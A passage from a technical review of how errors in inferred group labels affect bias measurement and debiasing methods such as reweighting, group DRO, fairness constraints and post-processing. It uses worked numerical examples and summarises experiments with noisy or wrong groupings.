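In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 cases, 500 belong to a hidden minority. A classifier is wrong on 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. A *broad detector* flags 1,000 cases as minority, 400 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. A *cautious detector* flags 200 cases, all correctly, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%.

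### Reweighting and resampling

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on case *i* and *n* is the number of cases. Reweighting instead minimises

Σᵢ w(gᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σᵢ w(gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the group label of case *i* and w(gᵢ) is the weight of that group. Suppose flagged cases count 20 times and all others once. The broad detector's flagged cases then have a weight of 20,000 and the others 9,000. The minority's weight is 400 × 20 + 100 = 8,100, or 28% of the total.

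Resampling draws equally from every group when it builds each batch of training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write its objective as the average of the group averages:

(1/*k*) Σ_g (average loss in group *g*)

where *k* is the number of groups. Here the labels also determine the weights, because each case in a small group counts for more.

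| Labels | Flagged | Correct | Minority's share of weight, factor of 20 | Minority's share of weight, equal groups | Effective number of minority cases, factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | 500 | 500 | 51% | 50% | 500 |
| Broad detector | 1,000 | 400 | 28% | 21% | 410 |
| Cautious detector | 200 | 200 | 31% | 52% | 230 |
| Random flags | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% | 103 |

When each flagged case counts 20 times as much as an unflagged one, the minority's share of the total weight is similar with both detectors. A larger factor raises that share only a little with the broad detector, because the share can never exceed the detector's precision of 40%. With the cautious detector, the share reaches 50% at a factor of 46. Giving the flagged and unflagged groups equal total weight has much the same effect for this detector, because each of its 200 flagged cases then counts 49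 times as much as an unflagged one.

The cautious detector's larger share comes from fewer examples. With a weighting factor of 20, its 200 flagged cases have 93% of the minority's total weight. The effective number, (Σw)²/Σw² over the minority, is how many equally weighted cases would give an equally precise average. A large network could memorise the 200 heavily weighted cases without learning anything that helps with the other 300 minority cases.

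### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

max over *g* of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the cases labelled *g*

where n_g is the number of cases with that label. The labels decide which losses enter each average. With the broad detector, the "minority" average is 60% majority cases, and this can change which classifier the method prefers. The two classifiers below are invented, and the flags are assumed to be unrelated to errors within each true group.

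| Classifier | Errors in true minority | Errors in true majority | Errors among flagged cases | Errors among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| B | 20% | 17% | 18.2% | 17.0% |

With true group labels, group DRO selects B, whose worst group has an error rate of 20%, compared with 30% for A. With the broad detector's labels, it selects A, because the flagged group's error rate is 18.0% under A and 18.2% under B. Lowering the minority's error rate by one point lowers the flagged group's by 0.4 points, while raising the majority's by one point raises it by 0.6. A change that helps the minority and hurts the majority therefore lowers the flagged group's error rate only if the minority gains more than 1.5 points for every point the majority loses. Moving from A to B gains the minority 10 points and loses the majority 7, which is slightly below that ratio.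 The cautious detector flags only minority members, so group DRO would select B with its labels.

Wrong group labels also distort the method's adjustment for group size. A network that fits every training example has a low loss in all groups, so concentrating on the worst one may change little, and the classifier can remain about as biased as one trained the ordinary way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the usual adjustment, which adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting. This gives more weight to small groups, whose training loss is a less reliable guide to new cases. The broad detector's group is twice as large as the true minority, so its adjustment is about 30% too small. The cautious detector's group is too small, so its adjustment is about 58% too large.

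Group DRO normally needs group labels for the validation data too. If the same detector supplies those labels, its mistakes also affect the choice of settings and final model.

### Fairness constraints and the shrinking gap

A fairness constraint limits the gap directly. Training minimises the average loss subject to

|error rate in group 1 − error rate in group 0| ≤ τ

where τ is the largest gap that the developer will tolerate. The labels enter through the two error rates. Wrong labels mix the groups, so the gap looks smaller than it is.

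Let *a* be the minority's share of the flagged cases and *b* its share of the unflagged ones. If the minority's error rate is *m* and the majority's is *r*, the two measured rates are

flagged: *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

unflagged: *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *r*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × (*m* − *r*)

For the broad detector, *a* is 40% and *b* is 100 out of 9,000, or 1.1%, so the measured gap is 0.389 × 20, or about 8 points, when the true gap is 20. For the cautious detector, *a* is 100% and *b* is 3.1%, so the measured gap is 19.4 points even though the detector misses 60% of the minority. When the group is rare, low precision shrinks the measured gap much more than low recall does.

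The derivation uses the same *m* for flagged and unflagged minority members, and the same *r* for flagged and unflagged majority members. It therefore assumes that errors are independent of the flag within each true group.

In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding result for training. They assume that the flagged and unflagged cases are each a mixture of random samples from the two true groups. The true gap is then at most τ exactly when the measured gap is at most τ(*a* − *b*). To keep the true gap within 5 points, a developer must therefore limit the broad detector's measured gap to 1.9 points. If the developer limited the measured gap to 5 points instead, the true gap could be almost 13 points.

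This correction requires an estimate of *a* − *b*, and it does not restore the lost information. With 1,000 flagged cases, the measured gap of 8 points has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Dividing both by 0.389 gives a gap of 20 points with a standard error of 3.2, compared with 2.1 if the true group labels were available. Lamy and colleagues also note that noisier labels require more data. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) gives a method that handles several groups at once and measures disparity as the ratio of the worst group's performance to the best group's, instead of the difference.

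The same shrinkage can make an audit miss a real disparity. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies audits that target two adverts at the same audience and compare who receives them. In its simulations, audits that ignored errors in the inferred demographics could miss a disparity when it was small or when there was little data. Correcting for the error rates made these disparities detectable, but to estimate those rates, the auditor needs people whose true demographics are known.

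### Post-processing

Post-processing leaves the classifier as it is and changes some of its answers. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, analyse a method that aims for *equalised odds*, meaning that both groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. For each group *g*, the method chooses a probability p₁(*g*) of keeping a positive answer and a probability p₀(*g*) of changing a negative answer to a positive one. If the classifier's sensitivity in the group is s(*g*), its new sensitivity is

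s(*g*) × p₁(*g*) + (1 − s(*g*)) × p₀(*g*)

The method picks the probabilities that cause the fewest errors while making both this value and the false positive rate equal across the two groups. It uses group labels to estimate the rates and later to look up the right probabilities for each new case.

Awasthi and colleagues allow wrong labels only in the first step. They prove that the method never increases the gap in sensitivity or in false positive rate under two conditions:

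- Among cases with the same true group and true class, the classifier's answer is independent of the inferred group label.
- In each class, the share of the minority labelled as majority and the share of the majority labelled as minority add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

The broad detector misses 20% of the minority and wrongly flags 6.3% of the majority. If these error rates are the same in both classes, it easily meets the second condition.

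The proof also limits the remaining gap. It is at most the original gap multiplied by

(minority's share of unflagged cases) + (majority's share of flagged cases)

For the broad detector, this factor is 1.1% + 60%, or about 61%. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 60% for the minority and 80% for the majority, a gap of 20 points. After post-processing, the gap is at most about 12 points with the broad detector and at most 0.6 points with the cautious one. For random flags the factor is 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

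With the broad detector's flags, sensitivity appears to be 72% among flagged cases and 79.8% among unflagged ones. If we consider only sensitivity, the method could close this gap by changing about one in ten of the majority's positive answers to negative. The majority's true sensitivity would then fall to about 72%, while the minority's would stay at 60% because the method detects no additional minority cases. This would narrow the true gap to 12 points.

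Random label errors therefore make this method change too few answers. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, in one balanced special case, the resulting classifier makes no more errors overall than one corrected with true group labels, because it changes fewer answers. But their theorem assumes that the true group of each new case is known, a condition that few organisations that need a detector could meet.

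### When flags follow errors

Many detectors flag examples based on the classifier's errors or predictions. This breaks the independence assumption, so the measured gap can be larger than the true one.

In every row of the table below, the broad detector flags 400 minority and 600 majority cases, so its precision and recall stay the same. In the second and third rows, the flagged cases include every error in the minority and 300 of the 950 errors in the majority. In the third row, the classifier's error rate is 10% in both groups.

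| Flags | Errors among flagged cases | Errors among unflagged cases | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of errors | 18% | 10.2% | 8 points | 20 points |
| Favour errors | 45% | 7.2% | 38 points | 20 points |
| Favour errors, no true gap | 35% | 7.2% | 28 points | 0 points |

Precision and recall are therefore not enough to tell whether a detector understates or exaggerates a gap. Dividing the measured gap by 0.389 would increase the error in the second row, giving an estimate of 97 points.

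Sample splitting does not help if the detector also uses errors to flag new cases. It helps more when the detector assigns new cases to groups using only their descriptions, as in the student-grant audit. Even then the independence assumption may fail, because cases whose descriptions resemble those of earlier errors can be difficult for other reasons.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when an audit infers race from other data, errors in the inferred race can hide a real disparity. The errors can also create a false one if they correlate with the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained.

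When wrong group labels exaggerate the gap between groups, the method overcorrects. Awasthi and colleagues construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which the classifier detects 65% of positives in the first group and 60% in the second, with no false positives. In the first group, 15% of the missed positives, or about 5% of all positives, are wrongly labeled as belonging to the second group. The classifier therefore appears to detect 69% of positives in the first group and 57% in the second. To close this apparent gap of 12 points, the method changes 17% of the first group's positive predictions to negative. The classifier then detects only 54% of the first group's positives, so that group goes from 5 points ahead of the second to 6 points behind.

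The same paper reports that on Adult, a standard income dataset, bias rose sharply when only misclassified people had wrong group labels.

### Bounds that don't require independence

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that also covers systematic errors. It applies to constraints that compare a group's rate, such as its error rate, with the overall rate. If the flagged group satisfies the constraint, the true group can violate it by at most the *total variation distance* between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of cases, between the share of the flagged group that falls in the set and the share of the true group that does.

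For the broad detector, the 600 majority cases make up 60% of the flagged group and none of the true minority. If no two cases are identical, the distance is 0.6 and the bound is 60 points. The 300 minority members that the cautious detector misses make up 60% of the minority and none of its flagged group, so its distance and bound are the same. In general, the distance is 1 minus the lower of precision and recall.

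Wang and colleagues show that the distance is at most the share of the true group that the labels miss, but only if the inferred group is as large as the true one. The broad detector misses 20% of the minority but flags twice as many cases as the minority contains, so this bound doesn't apply. Using 0.2 as the distance would understate the possible violation by a factor of three.

The bound is loose, but large violations are possible. Suppose flagged and unflagged cases both have a 10% error rate, so the measured gap is zero. All 100 errors among the flagged cases could be on minority members, and the classifier could also be wrong on all 100 minority members that the detector missed. The minority's true error rate would then be 40%, compared with 8.4% for the majority. Under the independence assumption, a measured gap of zero would mean a true gap of zero.

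Wang and colleagues turn these ideas into two training methods that guarantee the constraint for the true groups, if a solution exists:

- One requires the constraint to hold for every possible group within the given distance of the flagged one. At a distance of 0.6 this is hopeless, because such a group could always consist of at least 60% errors if the classifier makes any errors at all.
- The other uses the minority's share of the flagged and unflagged cases, here 40% and 1.1%. It considers every way of distributing the minority members between correct and incorrect answers, and requires the constraint to hold in the worst one. In the example with 10% errors, the worst case is the minority error rate of 40%, or 30 points above the overall rate.

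The second method requires much less of the classifier, but it needs a dataset with both true and inferred group labels. Both methods can also lose accuracy by guarding against a pattern of label errors that does not occur.

### Probabilities in place of flags

A flag doesn't record how uncertain the detector is. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to each person's most likely group and still be unfair with respect to the true groups. Suppose half the population lives in districts where 45% of people belong to a minority, and the other half in districts where 5% do. The most likely group is "majority" for everyone. A classifier that approves only people from the 5% districts passes any fairness test based on these labels, because they put everyone in the same group.

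Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use the probabilities themselves. Their version of group DRO minimises

max over *g* of [(1/ñ_g) Σᵢ qᵢg ℓᵢ + C/√ñ_g]

where qᵢg is the estimated probability that case *i* belongs to group *g*, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with the size adjustment. A photograph whose background shows both land and water can count as 60% land and 40% water, so its loss enters both averages.

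Accurate probabilities can remove the dilution entirely. If qᵢg equals the true share of members of *g* among all cases with the same input and class, weighting each loss by qᵢg gives the true group's total loss on average, because the loss depends only on the input and the class. This requires no independence assumption, so it holds even if difficult cases are more common in one group.

Probabilities have this advantage only if they distinguish the 400 minority members among the flagged cases from the 600 outsiders. If the broad detector's user knows only that 40% of flagged cases and 1.1% of unflagged cases belong to the minority, the flagged cases supply 80% of the minority's estimated weight and the unflagged cases 20%. When flags are independent of errors, the estimated minority error rate is then 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 10.2%, or 16.4%, which is even further from the true 30% than the 18%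 measured with plain flags.

Ghosal and Li support their method with experiments but give no guarantee for cases where the group probabilities are wrong. In a simulation with 4,000 points, they trained a group predictor on 100 labelled examples. It often gave uncertain predictions for the rare groups. A classifier trained with the predictor's probabilities relied less on the spurious feature than one trained with its most likely labels. The main version of their method also learns to predict groups from true group labels on some validation data, so the user must already know which trait to predict.

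### Scaling a correction to its reliability

Even a correctly defined group can be too small for a precise correction. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) address this for models that predict how much an intervention, such as a discount, changes each person's behaviour. They compare the model's average prediction for a group with the effect measured in a randomised experiment. The difference, B, estimates the group's true bias *b* with standard error σ. They then subtract γB from each prediction in the group, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

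The expected squared bias that remains is

(1 − γ)²*b*² + γ²σ²

The first term is the bias left uncorrected, and the second is the noise that the correction adds. The sum is smallest when

γ = *b*²/(σ² + *b*²)

With a standard error of 4 points, γ is 0.8 for a bias of 8 points and 0.2 for a bias of 2 points. In the second case, the expected squared bias is 4 with no correction, 16 with a full correction and 3.2 with a correction scaled by γ, so a full correction can be worse than none. In data from an experiment at Booking.com, full corrections increased the most extreme negative bias among countries, while scaled corrections did not.

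The true *b* is unknown, so users have to estimate γ from the data, and they need new data to judge the correction.

The formula accounts for sampling noise but not for errors in who is assigned to the group. Suppose a model's predictions are 20 points too high for the minority and correct on average for everyone else. The broad detector's flagged group then has an average bias of 8 points. With enough data, the estimate is precise and γ is close to 1, so the method subtracts about 8 points from the prediction for every flagged case. Predictions are then about 12 points too high for the 400 flagged minority members, about 8 points too low for the 600 other flagged cases, and still 20 points too high for the 100 minority members the detector missed.

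Persson and colleagues require groups to be defined independently of the steps that detect and correct the bias. Clusters based on information from before the experiment can qualify. A group chosen for its large measured bias qualifies only if the bias is measured again on new data.

### Random and systematic label errors

Awasthi and colleagues give examples in which independence is plausible. Someone might infer gender from height while the classifier predicts job performance from grades, or crowdworkers might mislabel people at the same rate whatever the classifier predicts. A detector's mistakes are rarely independent in this way, because the detector often uses the classifier's own errors, predictions or embeddings.

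Systematic mistakes by the detector affect debiasing as well as the measured gap. If the broad detector misses 100 minority members at random, they resemble the 400 it finds, so a model that learns to classify the 400 will probably do better on the 100 too. But suppose the minority is wolves on grass and the detector misses exactly those photographed at night. Debiasing then does little to push the model to improve on them, and the flagged images include no wolves on grass at night for it to learn from.

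The effect of the 600 outsiders depends just as much on which examples they are. If they are a random sample of the majority, most of them follow the spurious correlation, so extra weight on them partly cancels the benefit of the 400 correct flags. If 300 of them have wrong class labels, those 300 make up 3% of the data but get 21% of the weight at a factor of 20. Group DRO could keep putting extra weight on such a group, because no useful classifier can match its wrong labels.

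Systematic false alarms can also help. On Waterbirds, some of Just Train Twice's false alarms were landbirds on water, and giving them extra weight discourages the model from using the background. Judging such a detector by the minority's share of the weight would understate its value.

Wrong class labels create a further problem when they are more common in one group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which one group's class labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. A classifier appears to have a sensitivity of 50% in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 50% in the first and 67% in the second, and even perfect group labels would not reveal the difference.

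An auditor can test the independence assumption by collecting true group labels for a sample and checking whether flagged and unflagged members of the same true group have similar error rates. This can require many labels when the group is rare. Only 1.1% of the cases that the broad detector leaves unflagged belong to the minority, so an auditor would have to label about 4,500 unflagged cases by hand to find 50 minority cases.

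## Experiments that give debiasing the wrong groups on purpose

Theory can bound the damage that wrong group labels do, but experiments are needed to learn how real networks respond to them. Alloula and colleagues ran such experiments with 306 trained models, choosing the groups themselves and including some they knew to be wrong. They used no detector, so the results show how a grouping affects debiasing regardless of how the grouping was found.

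### A gap along the wrong attribute

Each case in these experiments has a class and two yes-or-no attributes, A and S. The researchers planted a spurious correlation between A and the class, and made it stronger when S = 0 than when S = 1. In 10,000 training cases, the mix would be:

| | Aligned | Conflicting | Share conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| S = 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
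| All | 8,750 | 1,250 | 12.5% |

In the test data, all eight combinations of class, A and S are equally common, so A says nothing about the class.

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of aligned cases and 60% of conflicting ones, whatever the value of S. On data with the same mix of cases as the training data, its accuracy is 96.1% for S = 0 and 90.4% for S = 1. An auditor would find a real gap of almost 6 points between the two groups, although S does not cause the classifier's errors. On the test data, accuracy is 79% in both groups.

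The trained models roughly fit this pattern. On validation data with the planted correlation, the gap between the S groups was 0.03 to 0.12, depending on the dataset. On the unbiased test data, the gap was clear only for handwritten digits (0.19); for chest X-rays it was weak (0.05). The gap on the digits may have remained because the network learned to rely more on A when S = 0, where A matches the class 95% of the time.

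The experiments used four datasets of images and text, and four debiasing methods. Two of the methods, resampling and group DRO, reweight the data. *DomainInd* gives each group its own output layer on top of a shared network. *CFair* trains the embedding so that, among cases of the same class, it reveals as little as possible about the group. The experiments tested each method with up to 15 groupings, some built from A, S and the class, others random or deliberately noisy.

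### How much the grouping matters

The experiments score classifiers by AUC, called AUROC in the X-ray audit, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the two reweighting methods, depending only on the choice of groups, AUC ranged from about 0.07 above ordinary training to about 0.08 below it. The largest drop for any method was 0.14, from CFair on the digits.

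Grouping by S made generalisation worse in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two combinations unaccounted for, but S was usually harmful either way. Random groups usually made generalisation worse too. An earlier workshop abstract, *On Optimal Subgroups for Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, reports that group DRO "completely fails" on a toy image task when the groups mix aligned and conflicting examples.

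One might reply that a developer who finds a gap along S wants to close that gap, and doesn't much care about AUC on an artificial test set. But grouping by S failed at this too:

| Training | Accuracy in the worse S group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% |
| Debiasing with groups defined by S | 69.4% |
| Debiasing with groups defined by A and class | 77.9% |
| Debiasing with groups defined by A, class and S | 79.2% |

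Defining the groups by something other than S helped the worse S group most. This matters for detectors because most of them look for a set of cases with visibly lower accuracy, such as the worse S group.

Splitting the right groups more finely changed little. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which tests a variant of group DRO on a text-labelling task, likewise found its method stable across groupings of similar fineness. Reweighting isn't guaranteed to help even with sensible groups. In the same paper, standard DRO lowered the average group loss, but its labels were less accurate than those from ordinary fine-tuning, by 2.1 points on the main score.

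### Why balancing by S changes nothing

Resampling can only change how common each kind of case is. One can therefore ask how close a grouping brings the training data to the unbiased test data. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With U for the unbiased distribution and R for the reweighted one, it is

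D(U‖R) = Σ U(*c*) ln(U(*c*)/R(*c*))

summed over the eight combinations *c*. Each row of the table below stands for two combinations with the same share, one for each class.

| Combination | Unbiased | Balanced by S | Balanced by A and class | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, aligned | 12.5% | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| S = 0, conflicting | 12.5% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, aligned | 12.5% | 20% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
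| S = 1, conflicting | 12.5% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Divergence from unbiased | 0 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

The two S groups already contain half the data each, so balancing them leaves every share as it was in training. The divergence is

2 × 0.125 × [ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)]

= 0.25 × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527

Grouping by A and class gives four groups. The two aligned ones hold 43.75% of the data each and the two conflicting ones 6.25%. Balancing gives each of them 25%, so every conflicting case counts four times as much as before and every aligned case about 0.57 times as much. Now the sum is

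0.25 × (−0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 − 0.470) = 0.113

Something is left over because most conflicting cases have S = 1, and this balancing doesn't correct for that. Adding S to the groups does, and the divergence falls to zero. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order. That order would give 0.344 and 0.098 for the first two groupings, so its published figures must come from the formula above.)

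Balancing by A alone also leaves the divergence at 0.527, as does balancing by the class alone, by S and the class, or by A and S. Only groups that combine A with the class separate aligned cases from conflicting ones. So even when a detector correctly identifies "snow" as the troublesome feature, the groups must also be split by animal before they are useful for resampling.

The calculation explains why grouping by S doesn't help, but not why it does harm. Random groups also leave the divergence at 0.527, and they tended to do harm too. Perhaps the methods themselves do some harm, for example by making training noisier, and only a useful grouping outweighs it. Group DRO could gain a little from S, since it can shift weight towards S = 1. But even if it put all its weight there, only 20% of the weight would fall on conflicting cases, and it would ignore half the data.

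Balancing by S has zero benefit partly because the experiment splits S evenly. If only a tenth of the cases had S = 1, balancing by S would raise the conflicting share from 6.5% to 12.5%. Real attributes are rarely split evenly, so a wrong grouping may sometimes help by accident. The calculation also requires knowing the distribution on which the classifier will be used. The experimenters knew it because they had built it, but a hospital usually doesn't. If the correlation also held at the hospital, balancing it away could lower accuracy.

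### Noisy labels for the right groups

To test the effect of noisy group labels, Alloula and colleagues started from the correct groups and gave a randomly chosen share of the cases new labels, drawn in proportion to the groups' sizes. Performance began to fall once this share passed 10%, but the reweighting methods still beat ordinary training. DomainInd was sensitive even to low noise.

The divergence explains the tolerance to redrawn labels. Redrawing 10% of the labels raises the divergence only from 0.113 to 0.116. Redrawing half raises it to about 0.19, still far below the 0.527 that perfectly accurate S labels give.

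The half-random labels beat the error-free S labels because the S labels are accurate only about S. As a detector of conflicting cases, S = 1 has a recall of 80% (1,000 of 1,250) and a precision of 20% (1,000 of 5,000). The half-random labels mark the right groups, with errors scattered at random. By checking that the members of a detector's slice share a trait, a developer can't tell whether the detector gives accurate labels for the wrong groups or noisy labels for the right ones.

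However, 10% noise is mild compared with the errors of real detectors. With labels redrawn in this way, about 91% of the cases labelled as a given conflicting group still belong to it, whereas the error set of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds had a precision of about 45% for the conflicting groups together. Its mistakes were also not random, and the worst-case bounds for noisy groups in the previous section show how much non-random mistakes can matter.

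### Flipped labels in last-layer retraining

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about noise in an earlier paper, *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They studied *last-layer retraining*, which keeps a trained network's embeddings and refits only its final layer on a smaller dataset. They balanced that dataset by group, either by discarding examples from the large groups (downsampling) or by giving more weight to examples from the small ones. To add noise, they flipped each example's label for the spurious attribute with probability *p*.

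In a simplified model with unlimited data, both kinds of balancing provably give the same worst-group accuracy. This accuracy falls smoothly as the flip rate *p* grows, and equals that of ordinary training at *p* = 50%, where the group labels carry no information. Below 50%, random flips can reduce the benefit of balancing but can't make it worse than ordinary training.

With downsampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA's blond-hair task fell from 87.3% with correct labels to 83.8% with 5% of them flipped, 79.2% with 10% and 77.3% with 20%. These figures are averages over ten draws of the data.

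Flipped labels affect rare groups most. CelebA's official validation set, for example, has 3,056 blond people, of whom only 182 are men. Half of this set served as retraining data. If 5% of the gender labels in the full set flip, about 173 of the 182 men keep the right label, but about 144 blond women are mislabeled as men, so only 55% of the group labeled "blond men" are men.

Noise in the group labels barely changed the results on Waterbirds. The retraining data came from the dataset's official validation set, where bird type and background are unrelated, so there was no imbalance for the group labels to correct. Robustness to noise on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is robust in general.

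The two studies define "10% noise" differently, so they disagree less than they seem to. A redrawn label usually places a case in a large group, because large groups are drawn more often. Flipping doesn't depend on group size, so it moves many cases from a large group into a small one. The table applies both kinds of noise to the mix of groups in Alloula and colleagues, using the formula of Stromberg and colleagues for the flips. Precision is given for each conflicting group, and the other columns show the conflicting cases' share of the total weight after balancing by A and class.

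| Labels redrawn or flipped | Precision, redrawn | Conflicting share, redrawn | Precision, flipped | Conflicting share, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 48% | 73% | 37% |
| 10% | 91% | 46% | 56% | 29% |
| 20% | 81% | 42.5% | 36% | 20% |

Redrawing 20% of the group labels harms debiasing less than flipping 5% of them. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether inferred group labels are good enough, and precision in the rare groups is a better one.

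Tolerance of wrong group labels also depends on the method. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that separates information about a sensitive attribute from the rest of the embedding. In its own tests on CelebA, ordinary training left a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced this to about 18 points with correct labels and 28.3 with 10% of them flipped. With 30% flipped, the gap was 53.1 points, so the method no longer helped even though most labels were still correct. Demographic parity compares decisions rather than errors, so these figures can't be converted to AUC or worst-group accuracy.

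Stromberg and colleagues also chose their settings on a separate set with correct group labels, which a developer who relies on a detector seldom has. Their results therefore understate the harm that noisy training labels would do in practice. Even a set with correct labels may contain too few examples of the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that this scarcity made the choice of models and settings unreliable.

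### Wrong class labels

Errors in class labels can cause errors in group labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) flips class labels in the retraining data and tests two methods that treat a model's errors as the minority group. RAD gives all the errors extra weight, while SELF retrains only on a class-balanced selection of the errors with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

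| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting with true group labels | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD after cleaning the class labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

The two error-based methods match the method that is given the true groups when the class labels are correct, but SELF does far worse than a coin flip when 10% of them are wrong. This is because SELF trains almost entirely on the examples with the highest loss, which are mostly mislabelled. The detector here systematically picks the wrong group, which does much more harm than randomly flipping group labels did in any of the other experiments.

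The cleaning step replaces each class label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the embedding. This works because a trained network places examples of the same class close together. Stromberg and colleagues warn that the same method is unlikely to repair group labels, because a network trained without them is not pushed to cluster examples by group. The experiments also assume that the embeddings come from a network trained on correct class labels. On the easier digits data, both methods kept worst-group accuracy at about 88% or higher at every noise level.

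### When correct labels make little difference

So far, "wrong" has meant a group that doesn't isolate the spurious correlation. A developer might also have accurate labels for a group on which the classifier does perform worse, find no spurious correlation, and want to train on more of that group's members. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works by fine-tuning models on digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They kept dataset size fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

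The choice of fine-tuning group often made no difference. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on them or on none of them. X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, yet adding more of them didn't reduce the loss on that group. Some of the groups with the worst initial performance also barely improved. On the skin images, by contrast, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it hadn't trained on any images from that source.

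The researchers' explanation is that extra examples help only when the network represents the groups differently. If the embeddings of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis look alike, an example of one teaches the network about the other. They prove a version of this: if the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings is at most ε within each class, then changing the mix of groups can change accuracy on either group by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. That bound is loose. The distance they measured between digits above and below 5 was 0.17, which allows a change of 34 points. The better evidence is that the measured distance correlated with the actual effect of the mix on every dataset they tried, including when they trained networks from scratch.

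In two large radiology models, balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the view or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 points. These effects are modest, and the paper shares authors with the 2025 paper on groupings, so it isn't an independent replication of those experiments. A developer can measure the distance before paying for more data, but this requires group labels for some cases, and the estimate is unreliable for small groups.

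Debiasing with correct labels for one attribute can also leave another group worse off. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) debiased software models for sex and measured the effect on racial bias, and vice versa. Five of the methods it compared worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%, but Fair-SMOTE and Fair-Generate worsened it much more. A developer who debiases only for the group a detector found risks the same harm to the groups it missed.

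## Experiments that debias with a detector's own groups

A detector used for debiasing is best judged by the final model it helps train. The most informative experiments compare that model with one from ordinary training and one trained with true group labels. They also report how accurate the inferred labels were and which labels were used to choose settings. Few studies report all of this.

### From GEORGE to synthetic images

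Later experiments follow the approach of GEORGE (2020) and Just Train Twice (2021). GEORGE clusters the examples in each class and trains the model to improve on its worst cluster. Just Train Twice trains on data with extra copies of the examples that an early model misclassified. Ciranni and colleagues list worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 62.6% for ordinary training, 76.2% for GEORGE, 83.8% for Just Train Twice, and 91.4% for group DRO with true group labels.

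Ciranni and colleagues' own method, Diffusing DeBias, appears to close the rest of the gap. One version runs group DRO using the errors of its biased model as groups and reaches 90.8%. The other weights the training examples by the biased model's losses and reaches 91.6%, slightly above the result with true labels. Yet conflicting images could make up at most about 31% of the biased model's errors, as calculated earlier.

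The choice of settings may explain part of this success. The image generator has a guidance strength, which controls how closely each synthetic image follows its class. For the weighting version, worst-group accuracy was 87.1%, 91.6%, 88.0%, 89.9% and 88.3% at strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The headline result is the best of the five, and calculating worst-group accuracy requires group labels. At the other four strengths, worst-group accuracy was still at least 24 points higher than with ordinary training, but lower than with group DRO using true labels.

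The method also improved results on a face dataset in which 99.5% of the training images follow a correlation between age and sex. Accuracy on faces that go against the correlation rose from 60.1% to 74.7% with group DRO and to 70.9% with weighting. The comparison does not include a result for true group labels on this dataset.

### How label quality affects the final model

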